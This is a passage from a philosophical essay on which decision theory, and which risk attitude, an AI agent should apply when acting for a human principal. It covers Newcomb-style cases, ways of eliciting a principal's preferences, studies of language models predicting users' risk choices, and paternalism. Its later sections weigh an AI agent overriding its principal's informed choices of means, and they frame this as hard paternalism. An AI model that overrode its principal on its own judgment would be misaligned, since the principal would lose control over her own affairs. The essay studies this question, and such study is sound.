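MacAskill similarly objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that nobody has said precisely which problems are fair or why success in them matters. Even if someone did, causalists would still say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so the comparison begs the question, as does the simplest version of "Why ain'cha rich?".

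The best answer from FDT's side, I think, comes from Abram Demski, who works on related theories.

He asks whoever sets a problem to say how agents get into it and how likely each version of it was beforehand. Followers of any theory can then score a policy, meaning a plan for every version, by its average result from the start. Causalists also have their own reason to care about these scores, because a causalist choosing a policy before the predictor acts would choose the one with the highest score.

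MacAskill's bomb example shows what this standard requires. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box. Under FDT, it should still take that box, even though the bomb will kill it.

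On Demski's standard, going left is the better policy. Even if the agent's life is worth $10 billion, always going left costs a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average, while always going right costs $100. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation to go left a reason to reject the theory. He can accept the averages, because he is asking what an agent should do once it sees the bomb, and that agent isn't helped by how well others do when they never see one. Demski's standard therefore has a clear rationale, but someone who rejects it hasn't made an arithmetical mistake. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate over such cases as an impasse.

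A comment on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* is more hopeful, suggesting that decision theorists may be in a similar position to people who worked with materials before modern chemistry. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists thought about materials in different ways, and it might have seemed that no way was best, until chemists found concepts that were far more useful than any of theirs. Another reader replied that the comparison works if the aim is to build useful agents, much as chemists make useful materials. But many people who argue about EDT want to know what they themselves ought to do, and more useful concepts might not tell them.

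### Judging choices and making them

Part of the dispute comes from using one name, such as "causal decision theory", for both a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A *criterion of rightness* is a standard for what makes a choice rational, such as "a choice is rational only if it has the best expected effects". A *decision procedure* is a method for reaching choices, such as a program that estimates the effects of each option and picks the best. Someone can accept the criterion without wanting to run the program.

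A causalist could hire a one-boxer before the predictor acts without contradicting her theory. Similarly, if the predictor will inspect an AI system's program before filling the boxes, she should write a program that one-boxes. By her theory, this is the right choice because the program she writes affects what the predictor puts in the boxes, even though she believes the program will choose irrationally when it reaches them.

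*Realism and Rationality* describes a case in which every course of action includes at least one choice that is irrational by the causalist criterion. A perfect predictor will fill the boxes next week, and an agent can have surgery today that guarantees she will one-box. Having the surgery is rational because it causes the predictor to put in the million, but she will then take one box, which is irrational. If she skips the surgery, she has already made an irrational choice.

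FDT's defenders count this seriously against CDT, because they think something has gone wrong if a theory tells its followers to stop following it. Garfinkel is less troubled, because philosophers say much the same about utilitarianism. Someone who calculated how much total happiness each of her acts would produce might do less good than someone who relied on ordinary habits, but few people conclude that utilitarianism is false. He thinks it is a more serious flaw for a theory to recommend a choice that is certain to make things worse, as FDT does in the bomb case. He admits that he has little support for this view beyond his own intuition.

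MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which decision procedure is best, and so shouldn't present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, which philosophers intend as criteria. Defenders of FDT reply that it is a criterion too, because it judges what an agent chooses and doesn't prescribe the steps by which the agent gets there. If they are right, the two sides disagree about rationality as well as terminology. But much of the disagreement about what to build disappears, since all three theories favour building a program that one-boxes if the prediction hasn't been made yet. This is partly why Garfinkel gives less than a 10% chance that research into the correct criterion will help prevent large-scale accidents with AI systems. He doesn't see how knowing what is rational would answer the factual question of which designs lead to disaster.

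The distinction also affects what a principal is asking for. If she tells a developer that she is a causalist and wants an agent to match, she may want an agent whose every choice meets her criterion. She may instead want the agent she should acquire by that criterion, which could well be a one-boxer. These two agents will choose differently when faced with the boxes, and the developer can't tell from the word "causalist" which one to supply.

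### What the agent can infer

The argument for the stance view depended on the premise that rationality permits either side. Anti-realists accept something close to it, since they think no fact about rationality forbids either choice. But this doesn't establish as a fact that the agent should go along with its principal, because anti-realists also deny that there are facts about what anyone should do.

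Some writers seem to derive the advice to "just do what you want" from the absence of facts about what one should do. Garfinkel objects that they might as well conclude that everyone should open souvenir shops. "Do what your principal wants" doesn't follow either. Gloor replies that such writers are reassuring people that they can go on caring about whatever they already care about, not laying down a rule. A developer who cares about respecting her customers' theories can therefore build an agent that defers to those theories, while one who cares more about making her customers rich can build an agent that one-boxes for everyone. If anti-realism is true, a causalist customer can complain about the second agent, cite her contract or buy a different product, but she can't point to a fact about rationality or morality that its developer has overlooked.

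Anti-realism limited to decision theory would help the stance view more. Someone could deny that there is a correct decision theory and still think it wrong to override people's choices about their own affairs. But then the reason to defer is the moral fact, and the absence of a correct decision theory only removes a possible objection. Garfinkel would also ask why the arguments against facts about rationality don't also apply to this moral fact.

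The reflection view has a similar gap. If a principal would reach a single conclusion after a year of thought, that is a fact about her psychology, and anti-realists have no reason to deny it. But they must deny that any further fact requires the agent to act on that conclusion.

Realism doesn't settle whether an agent should follow its principal's decision theory either. Suppose that EDT is correct and the agent knows it. EDT determines how the agent should pursue its aims, but not what those aims should be. If the agent's aim is to make its principal rich, it should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If its aim is to do whatever she would now want done, and she is a causalist, taking both boxes is certain to achieve that aim, so EDT recommends taking both, as do CDT and FDT. An agent can therefore follow the correct theory perfectly and still two-box for a principal who is wrong about Newcomb's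 problem.

Defenders of the correctness view will say that an agent should serve its principal's ends and ignore her theories about how to reach them. That may be right, but it is a claim about the duties of agents, and proving that EDT is the correct theory of rational choice would not establish it. The agent, like its principal, may also be wrong about which theory is correct.

### More than one correct theory

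*Decision-theoretic pluralism*, which the philosopher Adam Bales has defended, falls between the view that one decision theory is correct and the view that none is. It holds that neither CDT nor EDT is the single correct account of rational choice. A pluralist might say, for example, that two-boxing is rational in a causal sense, that one-boxing is rational in an evidential sense, and that there is no third sense in which one choice is more rational than the other.

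ESRogs, a commenter on Garfinkel's post, reaches a similar position by comparing decision theory with voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining voters' rankings can have all of a short list of attractive properties. People who learn this don't conclude that all voting systems are equally good, but they may stop looking for the single correct one. It seems attractive for a decision theory never to recommend a choice that is certain to make things worse, and never to tell its followers to abandon it. CDT has the first property, FDT has the second, and Garfinkel thinks no theory can have both.

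Garfinkel would rather give up one of the properties than the idea of a correct theory. In his analogy, someone who believes both that a politician is incompetent and that he is carrying out a brilliant secret plan should drop one of these beliefs, but needn't doubt that the politician exists. ESRogs answers that people have independent evidence that the politician exists. It is much less clear what independent evidence there is for a single correct criterion of rational choice.

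Pluralists can still think some choices are mistaken. CDT and EDT both recommend two-boxing in Greene's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, so a pluralist who accepts only these two theories will think an FDT follower who takes one box is making a mistake. Pluralists therefore have to say which theories they accept, and FDT's supporters will want FDT to be included.

An agent also can't safely switch between theories whenever it likes. Suppose the fee for not looking inside the opaque box in Wells's variant of Newcomb's problem is $1,000. The agent follows EDT and pays, then switches to CDT and takes both boxes. A predictor that is 90% accurate has probably foreseen this, so the agent expects $101,000 minus the fee, or $100,000. If it had followed CDT throughout, it would have looked inside for free and expected $101,000, and if it had followed EDT throughout, it would have expected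 $899,000. Each choice follows one of the accepted theories, but together they leave the principal worse off than following either theory throughout.

A pluralist agent therefore has good reason to stick to one theory when acting for its principal. Either its own theory or hers would do, but pluralism removes the main reason for preferring the agent's, which was that hers might be incorrect. The arguments from autonomy, representation and responsibility then favour her theory, provided she has one and applies it consistently.

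## Whether a decision theory can be elicited as a risk attitude can

Most people have never heard of Newcomb's problem. On the stance view, an agent can follow such a principal's decision theory only if she has one without knowing it, much as Kate has a risk function without having seen Buchak's formula. An agent can learn how cautious Kate is by asking her about a few bets or noticing where she eats. It is less clear that the agent could learn in the same way whether she is a causalist.

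### How alike the two are

Before applying a risk function to an option, one needs to know the option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. CDT and EDT differ in what one supposes when considering an act, and therefore in which probabilities to use. An evidentialist considering one-boxing puts the chance of $1,000,000 at 90%, while a causalist uses *q* for both options. An attitude to risk determines how much weight each chance gets only after these probabilities are set.

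Risk attitudes come in degrees. With r(*p*) = *p*^*k*, someone with *k* = 1 is neutral, Kate has *k* = 2, and higher values mean more caution. An agent that mistakenly takes Kate's *k* to be 1.9 will choose wrongly for her only in close cases. A proposal Nozick made in 1993 would allow degrees between CDT and EDT too. He suggested that people should give some weight to both kinds of reasoning, partly because he had noticed that they change their answers to Newcomb's problem when the sums in the boxes change.

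Suppose someone gives EDT a weight of *w* and CDT a weight of 1 − *w*, and the clear box holds *S* dollars instead of $1,000. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, EDT favours one-boxing by $800,000 − *S*, and CDT favours two-boxing by *S*. Her overall preference for one-boxing is then

*w* × (800,000 − *S*) − (1 − *w*) × *S* = 800,000 × *w* − *S*.

She takes one box as long as *S* is less than $800,000 × *w*. If she would leave $1,000 behind but not $200,000, her *w* is between 1/800 and 1/4. Her choice in the standard version of the problem can't distinguish her from a convinced evidentialist, because even a tiny weight on EDT is enough to make her take one box.

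So a decision theory can come in degrees, but it's unclear what the degrees measure. She may care about both kinds of reason, and the stance view can treat this concern much as it treats Kate's caution. Or she may be 25% confident that EDT is correct. In that case *w* measures a belief, and she would presumably want her agent to correct that belief if it is wrong.

Decision theories and risk attitudes also differ in how easily they can be explained by what a person values. Thoma gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. If the first £100 would do her more good than the next £200, she is still maximising expected utility. Risk aversion that no such explanation accounts for is called "pure" risk aversion.

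One could also describe an evidentialist as a causalist who enjoys leaving the clear box behind, but no ordinary taste would vary with the predictor's accuracy as this one must. To make the same choices as an evidentialist, she would have to value leaving the box at $800,000 when the predictor is 90% accurate, $200,000 when it is 60% accurate, and nothing when it is guessing. The supposed value just restates EDT's calculation. By contrast, most people already believe that a second £100 matters less than the first. Some of the evidence that people differ in their attitudes to risk may therefore be evidence that they differ in how much they value money, which an agent had to find out anyway.

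The biggest practical difference is that everyday choices often reveal a person's attitude to risk but rarely reveal her decision theory. People reveal something about their attitudes to risk whenever they buy insurance or leave early for a train, but causalists and evidentialists with the same attitude to risk make the same choices in these cases. An agent with ten years of its principal's bank statements could make a reasonable estimate of *r* but would have almost no evidence about her decision theory. Voting is one of a few possible exceptions. Someone might vote for the evidential reason that people like her are more likely to vote if she does, but she might also vote out of duty, and voting records wouldn't show her reason.

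### Why the answers interact

In a single choice, any attitude to risk can go with any decision theory, so an agent might be able to ask its principal about each separately. A theorem about free information shows that this is harder when a choice has several stages.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to avoid free information that she can use. Suppose she will learn one of several findings *e* if she looks. If she chooses an act *a* without looking, the best she can expect is

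max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × E[U | *a*, *e*].

If she looks first, she can choose the best act for each finding, so she expects

Σ P(*e*) × max over *a* of E[U | *a*, *e*].

The second figure is never lower than the first, because choosing separately for each finding is at least as good as choosing one act for all of them.

This proof assumes that an act's value before looking is the average of its values after looking. That assumption fails for Kate, so she would rather commit to the certain million before drawing one of the 100 tickets. The economist Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that violating the independence axiom can lead people to refuse free information in this way.

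The proof also assumes that the probability of each finding doesn't depend on the act. This assumption fails for an evidentialist facing Newcomb's boxes, because her choice is evidence about what she would see if she looked. So even a risk-neutral evidentialist will pay not to look in Wells's variant. A risk-neutral causalist would be happy to look in both cases.

Someone who can stick to a plan, like McClennen's resolute chooser, doesn't need to avoid information. An agent that keeps reconsidering its plans can cost its principal money, even when one with the same risk function that stuck to them would not. So an agent also needs to know whether its principal wants it to carry out plans that she would reject by the time it acts.

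The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues for a stronger connection. He starts from the principle that if someone will face only one real choice, what is rational to plan must match what is rational to do. He argues that this rules out every risk function except the neutral one and, with further assumptions, supports a form of CDT. If he is right, neither Kate's caution nor an evidentialist's one-boxing is a rational stance for an agent to elicit. Kate's defenders can reject the principle. She assesses the whole gamble before the draw and only what remains of it afterwards, so they see no reason why the two assessments should match.

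### Ten pairs of lotteries

Elicitation should be easiest for risk, since people have a lifetime of practice with it. The best-known method, from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury 2002), offers people ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries have a 10% chance of paying the higher prize. That chance rises by ten percentage points with each choice, so the last is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

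A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches, because the safer lottery is worth more on average when the chance of the higher prize is 40% ($1.76 against $1.60) but less when it is 50% ($1.80 against about $1.98). People who switch later count as risk-averse, and those who switch earlier as risk-loving. Participants made the choices for these amounts. In the main comparison, they then made them for amounts twenty times as large, first hypothetically and then for real.

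| Payments | Risk-loving | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, real | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| Twenty times as large, hypothetical | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Twenty times as large, real | 6% | 13% | 81% |

An agent that asked its principal hypothetical questions about large sums would often overestimate her willingness to take risks with real money. Holt and Laury's follow-up, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, reports that caution rose sharply with large increases in cash payments, while increasing hypothetical payments made no significant difference. It also notes that almost everyone in the original experiment made the low-payment and hypothetical choices before the real high-payment choices, so practice or earlier winnings could have affected the last set of answers. The follow-up collected new data to address this problem.

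Even accurate answers may not reveal whether someone's choices come from their attitude to risk or from how they value money. If Kate values money in proportion to its amount and has the risk function r(*p*) = *p*², she will choose the safer lottery six times. So will someone who is neutral about risk but values a sum of money by its square root. The difference matters if an agent uses the answers to choose something other than money. Kate would want it to be equally cautious about dinner, while the other person would want it to maximise expected enjoyment.

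Other methods don't reliably give the same answer either. Clatterbuck and colleagues review self-reports, observed behaviour, population data and several kinds of choice experiment. They consider some methods much more reliable than others, but find that results differ between methods and that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* draws the same conclusion about hypothetical choices from Holt and Laury's results, and adds that choices for small real sums don't predict choices for large ones well either. It therefore tries to induce high-stakes preferences in people playing for small amounts. Inducing preferences may help an experimenter, but an agent needs to discover the preferences its principal already has.

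On the other side, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that decades of psychological research show risk attitudes to be enduring, partly heritable traits that predict what people do outside the laboratory. Both claims could be true. A method might reliably show that Kate is more cautious than Nate while overstating how bold they both are. But an agent deciding whether to accept a particular bet for Kate needs to know how cautious she is, not just that she is more cautious than Nate.

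### One rescue or a hundred

Better measurement won't help if the principal's preferences conflict with one another. Thoma describes a rescue service that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves no one. Thoma expects that many people would choose the first, and thinks that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But suppose someone must make a hundred independent choices like this at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the second accident saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Always choosing the first now seems unreasonable.

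This pattern, which resembles a case from the economist Paul Samuelson, is very common but hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Suppose the coordinator prefers the certain rescue in any single case, however many people the service has saved in the others. She could plan to gamble all hundred times, or to gamble 99 times and choose the certain rescue in the last case. However the first 99 gambles turn out, she prefers the second plan, so the theory requires her to prefer it now. The same reasoning applies to the 99th choice, then the 98th, and so on, until no gambles are left in the plan. The theory therefore requires her to prefer never gambling to always gambling, but she doesn't.

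Expected utility theory implies that she has to change something, but it doesn't specify what. She could become bolder about single rescues, or more cautious about the hundred. She could also decide that the value of saving one more person depends on how many others the service has saved. An agent that made her preferences consistent before acting on them would have to choose among these corrections for her.

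Thoma avoids calling anyone inconsistent by assigning the two preferences to different people, such as a user who faces one choice and a designer who controls thousands. But a single principal can be in both positions. Suppose her assistant makes several hundred small purchases a year. She may want it to play safe if it asks her about each purchase, but to aim for the highest average outcome if it asks about the whole year's purchases. Her answers then depend on how the assistant groups its choices, and it has to group them somehow before it can ask.

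A causalist may also give different answers when asked about a single choice and about a policy. Her theory explains the difference, so the agent only needs to make clear which it is asking about.

### Language models that guess at a user's risk attitude

An AI agent may be able to learn about its principal in ways that a ten-item questionnaire can't. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for her, and then made 13 new choices herself. Ellis and Huang had Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predict these new choices repeatedly, with different information about her each time, and compared its predictions with what she chose.

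| Information about the participant | New choices that the model predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The instructions she wrote | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from her first 13 choices | 73% |
| Her first 13 choices | 74% |

So people conveyed their preferences slightly better by choosing than by describing what they wanted, and showing the model two well-chosen examples worked as well as giving it their instructions. The difficulty seems to lie in writing the instructions, since Claude's descriptions did about as well as the choices. A standard economic model of risk aversion that Ellis and Huang fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75%.

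These averages include questions on which almost everyone agrees. Given a person's earlier choices, Claude correctly predicted 99% of the answers to those questions but only about 70% of the others. Some of the errors may arise because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. Even so, an agent that gets three in ten difficult choices wrong is a poor proxy in the cases where a principal's attitude to risk matters most.

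Written instructions worked worst for people like Kate. Ellis and Huang counted how often each participant violated expected utility theory in the way that Allais described, or in the opposite direction. For each violation, out of a possible four, Claude's accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower when it used the participant's instructions and 2.6 points lower when it used the participant's choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain than someone who maximises expected utility, because they have to convey how they weight the chances as well as how much they value each outcome.

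Participants also had to decide whether to give an agent their choices or their instructions. When one would have worked better, 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than chance. This weakens the case for letting a principal decide how to inform its agent. When a participant's choices and instructions conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

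An agent that knows nothing about its principal must use a default. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to choose between a certain number of tokens and an even gamble worth ten tokens on average. The models chose for themselves, for another AI system, or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. A model that switches to the certain option at about 9.5 tokens counts as neutral on this test. Claude Opus 5 switched at about 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a human, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at about 9.6 and 7.8. But four of the nine models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, were about neutral in all three cases. Since most people in Holt and Laury's experiments were risk-averse, a neutral guess about an unknown human will usually be wrong.

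Mikaelson and colleagues also found that some models' caution varied with the amount of money at stake. GPT-5.6 was neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty when the gamble was worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at the lower stakes and 24% at the higher. A principal who tested such an agent with a small budget and liked its attitude to risk could find that its attitude was different when she trusted it with her savings.

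Guessing someone's risk attitude from their demographic group has its own problems. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had two older OpenAI models predict individuals' choices from demographic information, and both predicted more risk-averse choices than the people made. Their predictions were also less accurate in Chinese than in English. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people. One model classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. But when it compared gambles with guaranteed sums on behalf of the same people, it treated men and women almost identically.

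Liu and colleagues then trained the models to act more in line with each invented person's risk attitude, and report a clear improvement. But they had taken these attitudes from the same kind of classification, so a model could score well by applying its stereotypes more consistently, which would not help a cautious man or a daring woman. Ellis and Huang's test is more informative for the stance view because it compares the model's predictions with the participants' actual choices.

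### Would people correct their own choices?

An agent that predicted its principal's choices perfectly might still copy her mistakes. Under the reflection view, the agent should act on what she would choose after thinking the matter over. Experimenters have studied how people respond when invited to think over their choices.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people explicit arguments for the axioms that their choices had violated. Many kept violating them. Economists have often taken this as evidence that such choices reflect settled preferences. But the paper that introduced prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's influential account of how people actually choose, calls departures from expected utility theory "normatively unacceptable", according to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). It argues that people would normally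 correct them if they could. Kahneman later rejected a similar argument by another economist.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries, sometimes in ways that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. The experimenters pointed out these conflicts and let them reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2019 working paper makes a stronger claim, reporting that a majority wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices accordingly, and concluding that most of the violations were mistakes. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were also correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

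The two results may differ partly because of the procedures used. People are under some pressure to stand by what they have just done, whether that was endorsing an axiom or choosing a lottery. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method with one by Humphrey and Kruse that confronts participants more directly, without introducing the axioms in the abstract. It notes that both methods involve some "education" or "preaching".

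These experiments come closest to measuring the result of reflection that the reflection view relies on. They suggest that an agent could sometimes learn what its principal would conclude by showing her a conflict and waiting, but also that her answer could depend on where she starts. Defenders of the stance view can point to the people who kept their choices after hearing the arguments, since those people's considered attitude differs from the orthodox one. But if many others disown their choices within minutes, an agent that copies what its principal does may not be following her stance.

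They are less useful to the correctness view. If people accept an axiom when they see it clearly, that is some evidence in its favour, but they might also accept a bad axiom that sounded reasonable. And an agent can know that a principal has made a mistake without knowing what she should have done. One proposal is to estimate people's utilities with prospect theory and then choose for them whatever maximises their expected utility. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, objects to this even assuming that expected utility theory is the right standard. She doubts that the estimated utilities measure what they are supposed to, and points out that the method imposes neutrality about risk.

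Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment would be hard to run on Newcomb's problem. Their participants could restore consistency by changing a choice. Many people would probably accept both the rule "If one option pays more than another whatever is in the box, take it" and the rule "Take the option after which you would expect to have more money", but no choice in Newcomb's problem satisfies both. They would have to give up one of the rules, and the experimenter couldn't call their choice a mistake whichever rule they kept.

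### What to ask someone who has never considered the problem

People convey their attitudes to risk better by choosing than by explaining, so an agent should probably ask its principal about cases before theories. If her answers were consistent, three cases from earlier in the debate would be enough to tell the main theories apart.

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with a transparent box that holds $1,000,000 | Smoking lesion |
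|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Abstain |
| FDT | One box | One box | Smoke |

Someone who takes both boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem but doesn't smoke fits none of the three patterns. She may not accept that smoking is harmless in the example, or she may be answering by instinct.

To find out how strongly she holds her view, the agent could turn Newcomb's problem into a list like Holt and Laury's. It would put $1 in the clear box, then $1,000, then larger sums up to $900,000, and note the sum at which she starts taking both boxes. A convinced causalist takes both from the start, while a convinced evidentialist who is neutral about risk switches at $800,000.

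Someone who switches at $200,000 is harder to interpret. She may give EDT a weight of one quarter, or she may be a convinced evidentialist who thinks the predictor is 60% accurate rather than 90%. So the agent should also ask her how likely the opaque box is to be full if she takes one box, and if she takes both. Causalists and evidentialists who understand the case should agree on these probabilities, so the agent can also use her answers to check whether she has understood it.

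All these questions are hypothetical, and Holt and Laury's results are a reason to distrust hypothetical answers about large sums. It might be possible to run a small version for real money. The agent could put $10 in an envelope if it predicts that she will leave a visible dollar on the table, and nothing in the envelope otherwise. If it is right 74% of the time, whether she takes the dollar or leaves it, an evidentialist would value the envelope alone at $7.40 and the envelope plus the dollar at $3.60.

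However, the agent would have to be able to distinguish people who leave the dollar from people who take it. If 74% of people leave the dollar and the agent predicts that everyone will, it is right 74% of the time, but every envelope contains $10, so an evidentialist has no reason to leave the dollar. The agent might also predict choices about envelopes less accurately than choices between lotteries.

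It may be more useful to ask the principal about the work the agent will do. Suppose the agent is about to negotiate with another company that uses the same program. It could explain to her that if it holds out for a better price, the other copy will probably hold out too and the deal will fall through, although neither copy's choice affects the other's. It could then ask whether she wants it to treat this as a reason to give way. It should add that both copies are already running, so that a causalist doesn't answer as if she were still choosing their settings.

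The agent would also need to give her both sides of the argument, and ask again later with the sides in reverse order. If she changes her answer, she probably has no settled theory for the agent to follow. The agent is then like someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance whose tastes they don't know.

A defender of the stance view might say that this standard is too strict. If people settle how to trade good possibilities against bad ones by an act of will, as Murray and Buchak hold, then a principal can make up her mind about Newcomb's problem when the agent asks. She doesn't need to have held a view beforehand. But the decision must be her own, and an agent that explains the case, chooses the examples and words the options can influence it in many ways. A developer that wanted to rely on such answers could have causalists and evidentialists agree on the wording in advance, so that the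 agent doesn't write the questions itself.

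## What an agent owes a principal who is mistaken about means

An agent may find out which decision theory its principal holds and still think the theory is wrong. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams finds it odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although his desire and belief would explain why he drank it. The man has a false *means-end belief*, a belief about which actions serve a given goal.

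Suppose he asks a helper to pour him a glass from that bottle. The helper could *inform* him that it contains petrol. She could *ask* what he wants it for, since he might be about to clean a paintbrush. She could *decline* to pour it, which leaves him free to pour it himself. Or she could *override* him by quietly pouring gin from another bottle or locking the petrol away.

Suppose a man asks his agent for a drink from a particular bottle because he wrongly believes it contains gin. Telling him about the mistake is normally enough, because he will withdraw the request at once. If he has left the room and she can't tell him, it seems fine for her to pour gin from another bottle. He chose the first bottle only because he thought it contained gin, and he will be grateful when he finds out.

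People are often entitled to refuse to help with a decision they have no right to override. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser can't prevent a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it.

Someone who holds the correctness view wants the agent in Newcomb's problem to treat its causalist principal the way the helper treats the man with the petrol. She wants money, and the agent believes taking both boxes is a bad way to get it. How far the comparison holds depends on what kind of mistake she is making.

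### Four mistakes about means

Assume for now that one-boxing is right, so that the causalist really is mistaken. Her case is easier to judge next to three others.

| | What the principal wants | What would correct the mistake | Whether the outcome would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the petrol | A gin and tonic | Telling him what is in the bottle | Yes, at the first sip |
| Gambler | Money | Probability theory and the wheel's record | Not after one spin, but after a few hundred |
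| Saver | A comfortable retirement | Adding up her choices over thirty years | Usually, but too late |
| Causalist | Money | No fact, though perhaps an argument | No |

The gambler is watching a roulette wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and one green one. Red has come up ten times in a row. She thinks black is due, puts its chance at 75%, and tells her agent to bet $100 on it at even odds. She isn't betting for fun. If she were right about the chance, the bet would gain $50 on average. In fact, the chance of black is still 18 in 37, so the bet loses about $2.70 on average.

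The agent can explain that earlier spins don't affect the next one. If she doubts this, it can look up what happened after earlier runs of ten reds. If she were right, she should expect 300 blacks in 400 such spins, but the record will probably show about 195. A single spin is weak evidence, because she will win almost half the time anyway. A win wouldn't show that she was right, just as the lucky bet with the cautious client's savings didn't show that the adviser was right.

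Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a saver who picks the safer option every time she invests, such as a government bond instead of shares. Over a working life, this will almost certainly leave her with much less than a mixed portfolio would. Suppose, for example, that she has $10,000 and thirty years until she retires. Each year she can put everything into a deposit that grows by 1%, or into a fund that is equally likely to grow by 24% or shrink by 10%. If she always chooses the deposit, she retires with about $13,500. If she always chooses the fund, she has a 95% chance of ending up with more than that, and a better than even chance of about $52,000 or more.

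She can prefer the fund without becoming bolder. Suppose she has Kate's cautious risk function, r(*p*) = *p*², and values money in proportion to its amount. If she judges each year separately, she will avoid the fund every time, because a year in it is worth $9,000 + 0.5² × $3,400 = $9,850 to her, less than the $10,100 she would get from the deposit. But if she treats thirty years in the fund as a single gamble, she will choose it, because it is worth about $41,000 to her, three times as much as thirty years in the deposit.

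An adviser who wants to defer to her therefore has to decide what to defer to. Clatterbuck and colleagues write that she may be cautious both about each investment and about how much she will have when she retires, and that the two conflict. They add that advisers tend to offer clients packages put together by experts rather than full control over individual investments. But the adviser should first ask her why she is cautious. If a bad year would keep her awake at night, the deposit gives her something she wants, and she may not be making a mistake. If she only wants a comfortable retirement, showing her the two totals will probably change her mind. Letting her learn from the outcome would take thirty years, and about one time in twenty the fund would do worse than the deposit, which would make her seem right.

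The causalist is different because she already has all the relevant facts. She and the agent make the same forecasts, so the agent has no new evidence or arithmetic error to show her. If it overrides her and brings back $1,000,000, she can still object that it left $1,000 behind. If it overrides her and the box is empty, her complaint is stronger. If it obeys her and brings back $1,000, she won't be surprised or think that she chose badly.

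Repetition won't give the causalist evidence of a mistake either, because the winnings will match her forecasts however many rounds she watches. The gambler, by contrast, will see after a few hundred spins that black comes up less often than she predicted. The man with the petrol, the gambler and the saver could each come to see, by their own standards, that they had chosen badly, but the causalist could not.

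Williams's account of reasons doesn't settle her case. Roughly, he thinks someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from what he already cares about. Deliberation that leads from wanting gin to drinking petrol is unsound because it relies on a false belief. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about whether sound deliberation leads from wanting money to taking one box.

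The same difficulty arises if the roles are reversed. In the smoking lesion problem, an evidentialist principal who abstains already knows that smoking is harmless, so a causalist agent has no new information to give her. If an agent may override a principal whenever it is convinced that her decision theory is wrong, this agent may buy her cigarettes even though she has chosen not to smoke.

### Correcting means for the sake of ends

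One can defend overriding a principal's choice of means by arguing that it serves the principal's own ends. John Stuart Mill gives the classic example in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. Many people who oppose paternalism about ends, such as forcing someone to care more about her health than she does, are more comfortable with paternalism about means.

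If the bridge is only dangerous and not certain to collapse, however, Mill thinks the bystander should warn the man and let him decide, because only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Mill also assumes that the man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Philosophers call interference *soft* paternalism if it only prevents choices that aren't fully voluntary, for example because the person is ignorant of something important, and *hard* paternalism if it overrides informed, voluntary choices.

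The mistakes that the man with the petrol, the gambler and the saver make about means are also a kind of ignorance, so once the agent has informed them, there is usually nothing left to override. If the gambler understands the odds and still wants to bet, she probably wants something other than money, such as excitement. The causalist's choice concerns only means, but she isn't ignorant of anything. She is like a walker who agrees that nearly everyone who crosses the bridge ends up in the river but denies that crossing puts them there. Overriding her is therefore hard paternalism, even though its only aim is to get her what she wants.

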